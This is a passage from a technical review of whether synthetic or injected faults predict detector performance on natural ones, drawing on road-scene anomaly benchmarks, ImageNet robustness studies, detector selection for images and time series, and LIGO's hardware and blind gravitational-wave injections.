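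*Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) had already noted such reversals among earlier methods. One reason may be that the benchmarks score different normal pixels. RoadObstacle21 counts only the road surface, so false alarms on buildings or trees don't lower the score, whereas Lost & Found counts nearly the whole image. Scores can therefore drop at least as much between two sets of real objects as between pasted and real objects.

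The objects in Lost & Found and RoadObstacle21 are real, but researchers chose them, such as a toy or a box, and placed them on the road to be photographed. They are therefore injected faults, like the scratches in MVTec. These datasets avoid the artefacts of pasting, but they don't test novelty, such as an object that falls off a lorry and looks unlike anything the researchers thought to include.

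The internet photographs in RoadAnomaly21 come closer to natural faults because many show scenes that no researcher staged. But they over-represent striking cases that somebody thought worth photographing and sharing. Unknown objects fill about 14% of the pixels in that set, compared with 0.2% in the Lost & Found validation images. A large cow in the foreground is presumably easier to detect than a small piece of debris far ahead.

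### Synthetic corruptions and natural changes

Image researchers also test classifiers by altering their inputs. For example, they add noise, blur or artificial snow to a photograph of a dog and check whether the classifier still recognises the dog. Because they know the right answer, they can tell whether the change caused a failure.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether classifiers that withstand such artificial changes also withstand natural ones. The researchers ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The artificial changes included adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes calculated to make a classifier fail, and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog. For natural changes, the researchers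 used seven sets of unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, which another team had made by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set.

A classifier that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually also more accurate on new ones. To separate robustness from this general advantage, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − expected accuracy on the new images,

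where the expected accuracy is what standard classifiers with the same accuracy on the original images typically reach. Suppose that standard classifiers with 80% on the original images typically score 70% on the new ones, and that those with 90% typically score 80%. A classifier that scores 80% and then 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points. One that scores 90% and then 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, even though it is more accurate on both sets.

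Effective robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. Several classifiers with high effective robustness to artificial changes had almost none on ImageNetV2. Comparisons with the other natural sets gave similar results. Training on much more data was the only intervention that helped on several natural sets, and it didn't always work.

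Despite these low correlations, accuracy on the original images predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so a team could have relied on it to choose the most accurate classifier. The correlations concern only the small differences that remain after subtracting this prediction. Among the more accurate classifiers, the best gain on ImageNetV2 was about 2 points, and a correlation is hard to find when there is so little variation.

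Transfer was better where the artificial change resembled the natural one. Classifiers trained on adversarial perturbations had an effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two sets of video frames, where a classifier must stay correct across nearly identical frames. But the training also lowered their general accuracy. Classifiers based on ResNet-50, a common network, were on average less accurate on these frames when trained on the perturbations than when trained without them.

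Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness on new photographs better than average robustness across all corruptions did. But training on brightness changes gave classifiers little effective robustness on those photographs. An artificial test can therefore be useful for comparing systems but not for training them. He and colleagues found the reverse for injected bugs.

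All these results measure classifier accuracy, not detector recall. A classifier should give the same answer despite a corruption, whereas a detector should raise an alarm at a fault. The results apply most directly to false alarms, because a detector also has to tolerate harmless changes when there is no fault. If a road detector raises no alarm in simulated fog, that may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real fog or on an unfamiliar street.

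The study is only an analogy for recall, but its method would carry over. A team with many detectors could estimate the recall on natural faults that usually goes with a given recall on injected faults, then look for detectors that exceed it. This would show whether a new training method helps with natural faults beyond making the detector better in general.

### Which corruptions predict better

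Taori and colleagues averaged over a conventional list of corruptions and noted that other choices might predict natural robustness better. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* by varying the list.

Researchers measured how far training on one of 40 corruptions made a classifier robust to another. They grouped corruptions with similar patterns into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions and changes of lighting. The categories were also meaningful for 21 other classifiers, where robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories.

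The researchers then drew 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each row in the upper part of the table below, and correlated the classifiers' loss of accuracy on each selection with their loss on five natural test sets. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are two existing collections of corrupted images.

| Corruptions in the test | Average correlation with natural sets |
|---|---|
| 6, from two categories | 0.67 |
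| 6, from three categories | 0.69 |
| 6, from six categories | 0.72 |
| 12, from four categories | 0.72 |
| 12, from six categories | 0.74 |
| 18, from six categories | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-P | 0.65 |

The variety of corruptions mattered more than their number. Six corruptions from six categories predicted natural robustness slightly better than the fifteen in ImageNet-C. With 12 corruptions, the correlation with natural robustness fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as they were spread less evenly across the six categories. This agrees with the theory for detectors, in which adding injected faults reduces the share of natural faults whose kind is missing from the test only if the added faults are of new kinds.

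The improvement is moderate on average, though larger for some natural sets. For paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions, the correlation rose from 0.57 with ImageNet-C to 0.71 with the 18 varied corruptions. For ImageNetV2 it fell from 0.86 to 0.79, and the researchers could not explain the drop. The best set of corruptions therefore seems to depend on which natural changes a team expects.

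The correlation of 0.86 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and the same natural set, probably in large part because the two studies used different measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, which can be smaller for a classifier just because it is better overall. They state that their classifiers had comparable ordinary accuracies, but the classifiers range from a small network to a very large one. Their results show that a varied test predicts better than a narrow one, but not that it would predict effective robustness.

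### Matching the injected object to the scene

Recent studies suggest that varied injected objects are not enough if they appear in unrealistic settings. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a detector trained on street photographs in which an image generator had added up to three unknown objects to free parts of the road. The detector beat the best earlier results on real objects by over 16 points on Fishyscapes, 9 on RoadObstacle21 and 7 on RoadAnomaly21. The researchers point out that the first two sets, like their training images, show small, scattered objects from a car's viewpoint. RoadAnomaly21's internet photographs have other viewpoints and sometimes show dense groups, such as a flock of sheep. The earlier results varied across the three sets, so the gains only roughly measure the effect of these differences.

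A training method can partly make up for a poor match between pasted and real objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares two versions of a detector trained on pasted objects, one of which accounts for its own uncertainty. That version's advantage was greatest on a variant of Lost & Found, whose boxes and pallets differ substantially from the pasted objects.

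*CAVE* (2025) asks general-purpose AI models that interpret images to find what is odd in real photographs. The models did substantially worse on these than on two earlier sets of artificial images, one wholly generated and the other made by editing a detail in photographs. The researchers warn that a model may pass the test on edited photographs by noticing traces of the edit. The real photographs are also more cluttered and their anomalies more subtle, so artefacts may not explain the whole difference.

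Even within one study, injected faults can resemble real ones for one product but not another. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares how a detector represents generated and real defects in product photographs. For hazelnuts, the two groups overlapped and detection transferred well to real defects. For metal nuts, the generated defects formed a separate cluster while most real defects lay among the sound products, and the AUROC on real images was 0.66. Adding one real example of each defect type to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.84.

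## Studies that choose or train detectors with synthetic anomalies

A factory with no labelled defects must still choose a detector and may want to train one, often with only synthetic anomalies to work from. Several studies have tested how well this works by choosing or training detectors without real labels, then checking the results against real labels.

### Choosing an image detector

Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, propose a procedure that needs only normal pictures, and as few as ten of them:

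1. Split the normal pictures at random into two groups.
2. Turn the first group into synthetic anomalies.
3. Add the second group as normal cases, which gives a labelled validation set.
4. Run every candidate detector on this set and choose the one with the highest AUROC.

The synthetic anomalies come from two methods. CutPaste cuts a patch from a picture and pastes it back in the wrong place. The other method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, to blend two normal pictures inside the network, weighted 70% and 30%. The result usually has a realistic background and texture, but details of the object are wrong. Blending each of ten pictures with each of ten others gives 100 anomalies.

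The ten candidates were image networks of different sizes and designs, all trained on ImageNet. Each scored a picture by its distance from the three most similar normal pictures. The researchers tested them on 329 tasks. In 302, one species of bird or flower was normal and other species were anomalies. In the other 27, the anomalies were defective products from the MVTec dataset and a similar one, VisA. The table shows results for the harder version of the tasks, which counts only the species or defect type that is hardest to detect.

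| | Birds | Flowers | MVTec | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 102 | 15 | 12 |
| Best candidate chosen, diffusion | 66 | 59 | 4 | 0 |
| Best candidate chosen, CutPaste | 60 | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| AUROC of the largest network | 0.653 | 0.956 | 0.716 | 0.636 |
| AUROC of the choice, diffusion | 0.737 | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.643 |
| AUROC of the choice, CutPaste | 0.743 | 0.945 | 0.678 | 0.674 |
| AUROC of the best candidate | 0.826 | 0.990 | 0.785 | 0.752 |

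Choosing at random among ten candidates would find the best one in a tenth of the tasks. Choosing with diffusion anomalies did much better for birds and flowers. For birds, it also recovered about half of the AUROC that a team would lose by always taking the largest network. In the easier version, where all other species count as anomalies, it found the best candidate for 109 of the 200 bird species. It also ranked 42 of the 45 pairs of candidates correctly when results were averaged over all birds.

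For product images, choosing detectors with synthetic anomalies was hardly better than chance. Choosing with CutPaste raised the AUROC on VisA from 0.636 to 0.674, even though it found the best candidate in only one of twelve tasks. There was no such gain on MVTec, where taking the largest network would have worked better than the selection procedure.

This is discouraging for fault detection, because only the product tasks contain defects, while the bird and flower tasks use relabelled classes. Fung and colleagues suggest that the networks clearly distinguish both other species and the diffusion anomalies from normal pictures, whereas real defects are small and overlap with normal pictures. CutPaste anomalies resemble real defects more closely, but evidently not closely enough to rank the candidates.

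The researchers also tried a cruder validation set, whose anomalies were random photographs of unrelated things. Nearly every candidate had an AUROC close to 1 on this set, and the resulting ranking had almost no relation to the ranking on real anomalies. The test was too easy to separate good candidates from better ones, as tests with pasted objects are for recent road detectors.

A second experiment used synthetic anomalies to choose the wording for CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. The detector compares a picture with a pair of phrases, such as "a photo of a transistor" and "a photo of a transistor with defect", and there were ten pairs to choose from. For birds, selecting with diffusion anomalies gave the best pair in 64 of 200 easier tasks, and the default pair was never the best. But the choice raised the AUROC only from 0.971 to 0.973, and the best possible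 was 0.976. The pairs performed so similarly that the frequent wrong choices made little difference.

Fung and colleagues checked whether the total variation distance could guarantee their rankings. They measured it for one task from each dataset and got values between 0.53 and 1.26, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 because they did not halve the sum. With distances this large, one detector's error rate would have to be more than 50 percentage points lower than another's on the synthetic set to be certain of being lower on the real one, and good candidates are never that far apart. The procedure worked for birds and not for MVTec, yet the distance was largest for diffusion on a bird and smallest for CutPaste on an MVTec product. Four tasks are too few to conclude much, but the distance seems to be a poor guide to whether the procedure will work.

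### Choosing a detector for time series

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Goswami, Challu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways to choose among 19 detectors without labels. The detectors were for time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a heartbeat or the load on a server. Nine of the ten datasets came from the UCR archive, which has 250 series from fields such as medicine and spaceflight, and the tenth has measurements from 28 servers at an internet company.

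To inject an anomaly, they estimated how often a series repeats itself, then altered a segment that began at the start of a cycle. They used nine kinds of change, including reversing the segment, stretching its height, doubling or halving its speed, adding noise, and replacing it with a nearly flat line. They injected one anomaly into each copy of the series and chose the detector with the best F1 on these copies.

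They compared this with two other approaches. One chooses the detector that predicts the series most accurately. The other chooses the detector whose results agree most with those of its neighbours, on the theory that good detectors resemble one another. As a standard for comparison, they also used real labels for a fifth of the series in each dataset to choose a detector. The table shows the number of datasets, out of ten, in which a difference was statistically significant.

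| Basis of the choice | Better than a random choice | Worse than the choice with labels | Worse than the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected changes of height | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Injected flat stretches | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Injected noise | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Injected spikes | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Prediction error (mean squared) | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement with the nearest detector | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Several injected kinds combined | 7 | 0 | 6 |
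| Real labels for a fifth of the series | 4 | – | 7 |

Injected anomalies were clearly the best of the three approaches, and most kinds of injected anomaly did about as well as real labels. But the real labels were a weak baseline. Each UCR series has one anomaly and a domain averages 28 series, so a fifth of a domain's series provides only five or six anomalies for ranking 19 detectors.

The combined method in the table ranks the detectors separately on several kinds of injected anomaly, then uses the ranking that agrees best with the others. This works if most of the rankings are good. Goswami and colleagues prove a related result for a simpler method that adds up the ranks. They show that if each ranking is right more often than wrong about any two detectors, and the rankings' errors are independent, the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as rankings are added. Independence is doubtful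 here, because if none of the injected kinds resembles the real anomalies, all the rankings may put the same wrong detector first.

Two further reasons for caution are that the combination uses only five of the nine kinds of injection and that the researchers selected those five by looking at results with real labels. They argue that the selection should suit new data because it did well across all ten datasets. It would have been stricter to select the five using nine datasets and test them on the tenth.

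The other reason is that some of the "real" anomalies were also synthetic. The UCR archive mixes natural anomalies with artificial ones, and its makers added noise or distortion to 100 of the 250 series. Injected noise worked well for choosing detectors for air temperature data, and Goswami and colleagues think this is because the archive's makers had used noise to imitate failing sensors. If so, one set of injected faults predicted the results on another. Their breathing example is better evidence, because injected changes of speed worked well there and slow breathing is a common natural anomaly, for instance in sleep apnoea. They recommend that experts choose injections to match the anomalies they expect, which would help with known kinds of fault but not with novelty.

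In *RAMSeS*, Abdelmaksoud, Ding and colleagues (2026) criticise the method because it assumes that synthetic anomalies resemble real ones and may overrate detectors that agree with the rest. The second criticism is weak against the recommended version, which leaves agreement out. The first is valid, but it also applies to RAMSeS, which ranks detectors on injected anomalies too. RAMSeS differs mainly in adding borderline cases, some from a network trained to imitate normal data and some made by adding noise close to the limit of normal variation. It also builds a combination of detectors as well as choosing a single one.

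In the RAMSeS paper's comparison, RAMSeS reached an F1 of 0.83 on the UCR archive, against 0.66 for the method of Goswami and colleagues. On the server data, RAMSeS scored 0.89 and the other method 0.80, and on water-pump recordings both scored 0.86. The gain may come from the harder injected anomalies, from combining detectors, or from tuning the system's settings on a fifth of the series from the same three benchmarks.

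In one of their examples, a pump normally moved 32 litres a minute. Testing on small, borderline injected deviations, between 31 and 33 litres, led to the choice of a detector that looks for points in sparsely populated regions. When the pump failed, the flow dropped to 3.2 litres and the temperature fell slightly. The chosen detector had an F1 of only 0.52 on this failure, while a combination of four detectors had 0.87. Subtler injected faults are therefore not necessarily more like natural ones.

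### Training on synthetic anomalies

Training on synthetic anomalies goes back to the early 2000s, when researchers scattered artificial points evenly over all possible inputs and trained a classifier to separate them from normal data. With enough points, the classifier learns the boundary of the normal region, whatever the real anomalies are like. But the number of points needed becomes enormous when each case has many measurements, as an image does. Later methods make far fewer anomalies by altering normal cases, so their designers have to guess what real anomalies look like.

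Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, measured how much detection depends on the match between synthetic training anomalies and test anomalies. They trained three types of detector in 420 tasks. In 60 of these, they made the test anomalies by erasing a patch, flipping the picture or inverting its colours, so they knew exactly how closely the training anomalies matched them. The other 360 tasks relabelled existing classes, for example treating one digit as normal and another as the anomaly.

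The next table gives the AUROC of Deep SAD on small colour photographs. This detector learns to place normal pictures close to a central point and synthetic anomalies far from it, and scores a picture by its distance from that point.

| Anomalies in training | Test: erased patch | Test: flipped | Test: inverted colours | Test: other kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 0.999 | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
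| Flipped | 0.727 | 0.876 | 0.731 | 0.691 |
| Inverted colours | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.973 | 0.695 |
| Mixed geometric changes | 0.938 | 0.758 | 0.699 | 0.682 |

The AUROC averaged 0.95 when the training and test anomalies matched, but 0.65 when the detector was trained on one of the three simple changes and tested on another. A detector trained on erased patches would seem nearly perfect if validated on more erased patches, but would detect inverted pictures only slightly better than guessing.

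Training on synthetic anomalies that poorly match the test anomalies can be worse than training on none. Yoo and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder with a denoising autoencoder, which trains on altered pictures. When the test anomalies were erased patches, three of thirteen kinds of alteration improved detection, nine made it significantly worse, and one made no clear difference. The three that helped all changed a small part of the picture.

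Training on the right kind of alteration can still fail if the alteration is the wrong size. The erased patches in the test averaged 19% of the picture's width. Training with patches up to 40% of the width helped, but patches of 60% or more did harm.

An example with digits shows how training on synthetic anomalies can help when they closely resemble the real ones. An autoencoder compresses a picture and redraws it, and its anomaly score is the difference between the original and the redrawn picture. An ordinary autoencoder trained on sixes also redrew nines quite accurately, so its AUROC was only 0.549. The denoising version learned to turn rotated sixes upright. It therefore redrew nines as something like sixes, which produced large differences and an AUROC of 0.903. It had in effect learned to undo one particular fault, and nothing in this training would teach it to undo a fault of another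 kind.

Results were less extreme on the relabelled classes, which no single alteration imitates well. Nine of the thirteen alterations helped the autoencoder and two harmed it, while five helped Deep SAD and five harmed it. Rotating and flipping worked best for both. On industrial product defects, however, small pasted patches worked better than rotation, with an average AUROC of 90.9% compared with 73.1% in an earlier study that Yoo and colleagues cite.

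Researchers who already have labelled anomalies can easily find the alteration that suits those anomalies. Yoo and colleagues complain that many do this separately for each test set and then present the detector as needing no labels. The choice relies on knowledge that a new user will not have, so it inflates the published results even when every anomaly in the test is natural.

### Fitting the synthetic anomalies to the data

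Yoo and Akoglu, with a different Zhao, later looked for a way to choose the alteration without labels. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, describe a method called ST-SSAD. It needs a collection of normal pictures and a second, unlabelled collection that contains both normal pictures and real anomalies. It then alternates between two steps:

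- train the detector to separate normal pictures from synthetic anomalies;
- adjust the synthetic anomalies so that they and the normal pictures together look more like the unlabelled collection.

The normal pictures in the two collections already look alike, so most of the remaining mismatch should come from how the synthetic anomalies differ from real ones. For product defects, the synthetic anomaly is a dark patch with soft edges, and the method adjusts its size, shape and angle.

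The researchers first tested ST-SSAD on "real" anomalies that were also dark patches. They made 25 types by varying the size and shape of patches on pictures of carpet. For all 25, ST-SSAD recovered the approximate size and shape and had an AUROC of 1.00. The researchers then ran it on the five types of physical defect in MVTec's carpet pictures. The AUROC was 0.94 for discoloration, 0.79 for cuts, 0.59 for holes, 0.48 for loose threads and 0.08 for metal contamination. An AUROC of 0.08 means that a contaminated carpet nearly always had a lower anomaly score than a sound one.

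Carpet had the worst results of the four products. The table gives the average AUROC for each product, calculated from the results for 23 defect types. "Random patches" are dark patches of the same sort that vary randomly in size and shape. The last two columns show results for detectors trained without anomalies.

| Product | Types of defect | ST-SSAD | Random patches | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
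|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 8 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Carpet | 5 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Grid | 5 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Tile | 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| All | 23 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Detectors trained on synthetic anomalies did better on average than those trained without them, although Deep SVDD did best on carpet. Tuning helped much less consistently. ST-SSAD beat random patches on 13 of the 23 types, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its higher average came entirely from the metal grid. Random patches perhaps do well because they come in many sizes, so one may happen to resemble the defect.

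The method can tune only the properties that the synthetic alteration can vary. Oil stains are brighter than the tiles they appear on, but the synthetic patch always darkens the tile, so no setting could imitate them. The AUROC on these stains was 0.55. Random patches reached 0.84 on the same stains, which suggests that variety can sometimes make up for a poor match.

Tuning worked better for house numbers, where one digit was normal, another was the anomaly, and the method adjusted the rotation angle. Tuning had the highest AUROC in 16 of 18 tasks. For sixes against nines, it reached 0.94, compared with 0.82 when the angle was picked at random in each round of training and 0.71 when it was picked at random once at the start.

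Yoo's *DSV*, which predates ST-SSAD, describes a measure for comparing trained detectors without labels. The measure did better than a wide range of alternatives on 21 tasks, but a team must train every version of the detector before comparing them. *TSA on AutoPilot*, by Deforce, Lee and colleagues, extends self-tuning to time series, where the choice of alteration matters just as much.

All these methods reduce the need for labels, but they still need natural faults. ST-SSAD needs real anomalies in its unlabelled collection, and in each of the 41 tasks these were of the same single type as the test anomalies. A new production line has no such collection, though an established one may have one. Tuning on it fits the synthetic anomalies to the faults that already occur on that line, and a new kind of fault may be quite different from those.

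### When training on one kind of fault hides another

A detector trained on some faults may also become worse at detecting others. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, study this by comparing two detectors, one trained only on normal cases and one trained on normal cases and some labelled anomalies. They set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate and define the

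relative scoring bias = recall of the second detector − recall of the first.

The value is positive if the labelled anomalies helped and negative if they did harm. Fixing the false positive rate prevents a detector from gaining recall just by flagging more cases.

The bias is easy to calculate if the scores follow bell curves. For example, if normal cases have an average score of 0 and one kind of anomaly has an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, then the threshold is 1.64 and recall is 91% at a false positive rate of 5%. If training on another kind of anomaly lowers this kind's average to 1.5, recall falls to 44%, a relative scoring bias of −47 percentage points. The anomalies still score higher than most normal cases, but more than half of them fall below the threshold.

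Ye and colleagues also prove how many cases are enough to estimate the bias to a given accuracy. The guarantee is very cautious, requiring more than five million cases if a tenth of them are anomalies and the team wants to be within 5 points with 95% confidence. Far fewer should be enough in practice, since about 400 independent anomalies are enough to estimate one detector's recall this accurately at a fixed threshold. The anomalies in the comparison must also be a fair sample of those the detector will face, which is a harder condition to meet.

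One study tested six detectors on pictures of clothing, satellite data and recordings of radio spectrum misuse. Labelled anomalies improved recall on some classes of anomaly and reduced it on others, and both effects could be large. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern for floor tiles.

Synthetic anomalies can have this effect too. In one experiment, Yoo and colleagues used aeroplanes as the normal class and rotated aeroplanes as training anomalies for Deep SAD. Its average AUROC over nine other classes was higher than that of Deep SVDD, the same detector without training anomalies. It was better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse with cars and trucks, which had been among the easiest for Deep SVDD. The researchers' explanation is that pictures of cars and trucks show the ground, which sets them apart from aeroplanes in the sky. Rotated aeroplanes still have sky behind them,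 so training on them made the detector rely more on shape and less on the background.

A team that looked only at the average would have adopted the new detector without noticing the loss. Running the older detector alongside the new one and raising an alarm if either does can limit the damage, but their false alarms also add up unless the team raises both thresholds.

### Testing on held-out fault types

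These results explain why researchers hold out types of fault. With ten types, for example, a team trains and tunes the detector on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each type has been held out once. The difference in recall between the training types and the held-out types shows how much the detector depends on being trained and tuned on a type of fault. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models do the same with types of lie.

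The Deep SAD table above is a small example. Its three detectors scored 0.88 to 1.00 when tested on the type of anomaly they were trained on, but 0.56 to 0.73 when trained on one simple change and tested on another. The lower range better predicts performance on unfamiliar anomalies. Here it roughly matches the 0.59 to 0.70 that the same detectors scored on unaltered pictures of other kinds of object.

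The test should also include a detector trained without faults. Recall of 60% on a held-out type may be a partial success if that detector catches 40%, or a sign that training on faults did harm if it catches 80%. Both detectors should run at the same false positive rate, as in the comparison by Ye and colleagues.

How hard the test is depends on what counts as a separate type. In the table, training on mixed geometric changes gave 0.94 on erased patches, which were not among the training anomalies, while training on flips alone gave 0.73. If pasted patches and erased patches count as separate types, holding out one leaves a similar fault in the training data, and the score will probably be too high. Holding out a whole family, such as every fault that changes a small part of the picture, is stricter, but there are soon few families left to test.

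The number of fault types also limits the precision of the result. A thousand faults of one held-out type measure recall on that type well, but they are only one observation of how the detector handles an unfamiliar type. Ten types give ten such observations, and these may vary as widely as the scores for the five carpet defects, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.94. An average over types hides this variation, so the lowest score is often more useful.

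A team can easily tune a detector to a held-out anomaly type by accident. This happens if the team keeps the alteration that scores best on that type, uses that type to set the threshold, or reruns the test after each change to the detector. One remedy is to have another group keep a few types secret until the detector is final.

Failure on a single held-out type shows that a detector can fail on unfamiliar faults. Success on held-out types is weaker evidence that a detector will catch natural novelty, which may differ from every type on the list more than those types differ from one another. Splitting natural faults by date, as in the test of vulnerability detectors, is closer to real use, but few organisations have sufficiently long and complete records.

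## Records of working systems: gravitational-wave searches and network intrusion detection

Few teams have both tested a detector on injected cases and kept a good record of how it later handled natural ones. Physicists who search for gravitational waves have done both. They look for signals from space instead of faults, but they had the same shortage of natural examples, with none observed until 2015.

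### Injecting a gravitational wave

A gravitational wave slightly stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has two sites in the United States, each with two perpendicular arms 4 km long. Researchers use laser light to measure tiny differences in length between the arms. As two black holes or neutron stars spiral into each other, they produce waves whose frequency rises until the two objects merge. Physicists can calculate this waveform from general relativity, so a search program can look for close matches between the data and a bank of calculated waveforms, called templates.

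*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to test a gravitational-wave search. One is hardware injection, in which a laser pushes the mirror at the end of one of the detector's arms, changing the arm's length much as a passing wave would. This tests the whole chain from the mirror to the final analysis. The push differs slightly from a real wave, but physicists understand the difference well, and it matters only at high frequencies.

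In a software injection, researchers add the calculated signal to recorded data. This doesn't disturb the instrument, so they can inject enough signals to estimate recall over a wide range of masses and distances. They use hardware injections to check the software ones, and the two gave consistent results in the first run of Advanced LIGO, the upgraded observatory.

Some sources, such as spinning neutron stars, should emit weak waves continuously. During the same run, the team simulated 15 of these and recovered 14; low-frequency noise hid the other. Continuous injections have since become routine, and they ran almost around the clock during the observatory's fourth run, O4, according to *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (2026).

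Researchers estimate the false alarm rate separately, without injections. They shift the data from one site in time by more than a wave would take to travel between the sites. A real wave can no longer appear at both sites at once, so any remaining match must be a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts turns a few months of data into the equivalent of thousands of years of real instrument noise.

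### The blind injection of September 2010

Analysts at LIGO and its European partner Virgo also agreed to a blind test in which a few colleagues could secretly inject one or more signals, or none, and keep the answer in a sealed envelope. According to a LIGO talk (2017), this countered confirmation bias, because even a scientist who badly wanted a discovery had a reason to doubt an apparent signal.

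On 16 September 2010, scientists on duty noticed a strong signal about a minute after it arrived. They knew that it might be an injection but treated it as real and alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the apparent source. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how analysts estimated how often noise would produce such a signal. One hundred time shifts produced nothing as strong in the same mass range, which showed only that noise would cause such an event less than once in 23 years. The analysts then tried every shift in steps of five seconds on four months of data, equivalent to about 200,000 years, and found five events at least as strong, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six combinations of mass range and instruments, the final rate was about one in 7,000 years.

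The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They opened the envelope on 14 March 2011 and learned that the signal was artificial.

The search detected the simulated signal despite two mistakes in the injection, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*. The injection team had used old software with an outdated waveform and a sign error at one site. These mistakes made the simulated neutron star and black hole look like two black holes in the wrong part of the sky. The search's templates also ignored spin, although the simulated pair included a rapidly spinning object, so the search did not need an exact match.

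*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that, in an earlier blind injection, an automatic flag for seismic noise vetoed a simulated merger. The researchers thought they would probably have pursued the candidate anyway and ruled out seismic activity as its cause. Testing the templates alone would not have revealed that the flag could veto a merger signal.

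If a search detects the only blind injection it is given, we can be 95% confident only that its recall is above 5%, so blind injections are no substitute for large numbers of software injections. They are useful because they test both the program and the people running it, including how those people handle vetoes and decide whether to believe a result.

### The first natural signal

The first natural signal, GW150914, arrived on 14 September 2015, during an engineering test shortly after Advanced LIGO was switched on. It came from two black holes with 29 and 36 times the mass of the Sun, as telescoper.blog's *LIGO* (2016) reported. A burst search, which looks for short rises in power that appear consistently at both sites and uses no merger templates, flagged it within about three minutes. Template searches later confirmed the signal with greater confidence.

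Some of the team first thought the signal was an injection. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one member remembers an email about a loud event from Sergey Klimenko, a developer of the burst search. The member assumed that somebody had made an injection and forgotten to flag it. In LIGO's *Memories of 14 September 2015*, another recalls being greeted at the observatory with "we didn't do anything!" According to a LIGO instrument report, the team soon ruled out an intended injection, blind or otherwise, and then checked for accidental ones. Practising with injections thus made a little extra work, since the team had to rule them out before it could believe the signal. There were no blind injections in that run, and Biwer and colleagues wrote in 2016 that none were planned.

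The template search that found the blind injection of 2010 covered pairs with a total mass of up to 25 Suns. Abadie and colleagues had lowered the limit from 35 because noise affected the heavier templates more. The two black holes behind GW150914 had a total mass of 65 Suns, far outside that range, and the injection would not have revealed this gap. The collaborations had a separate search for heavier pairs, but finding the 2010 injection was no evidence that the separate search worked.

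After each of the first two confirmed detections, the team injected signals with similar properties. The table uses results from Biwer and colleagues to compare the two types of search on these injections and on the natural signals.

| | Template search | Burst search |
|---|---|---|
| Injections resembling GW150914 | At least 9 of 10 found | 28 of 34 found |
| GW150914 itself | Found | Found |
| Injections resembling GW151226 | 9 of 10 found | 1 of 10 found |
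| GW151226 itself | Found | Missed |

The injected and natural results agree, including on the burst search's weakness with the fainter second signal. But the team chose the properties of the injections after seeing the natural signals, so the agreement is a check on two known events rather than a prediction.

### Why injection works here, and where it stops

Injected signals are a good guide to natural mergers largely because general relativity predicts the waveform closely. About fifteen numbers describe a merger, including the masses, spins and position in the sky, so researchers can vary these systematically instead of inventing examples. They can also give a type of merger more weight if it turns out to be more common than they expected. They inject the signals into real noise from the same instruments that record natural ones. This keeps the background realistic, which is at least as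 important as the waveform.

Theory helps much less with a source such as a collapsing star, whose waveform physicists cannot yet predict well. Burst searches exist partly for these sources, but Biwer and colleagues tested theirs on simulated black hole mergers. Finding 28 of 34 mergers does not show what share of stellar collapses the search would find. Researchers could inject an invented waveform to test whether the search detects that shape, but nobody would know how closely it resembled the waveform of a real collapse.

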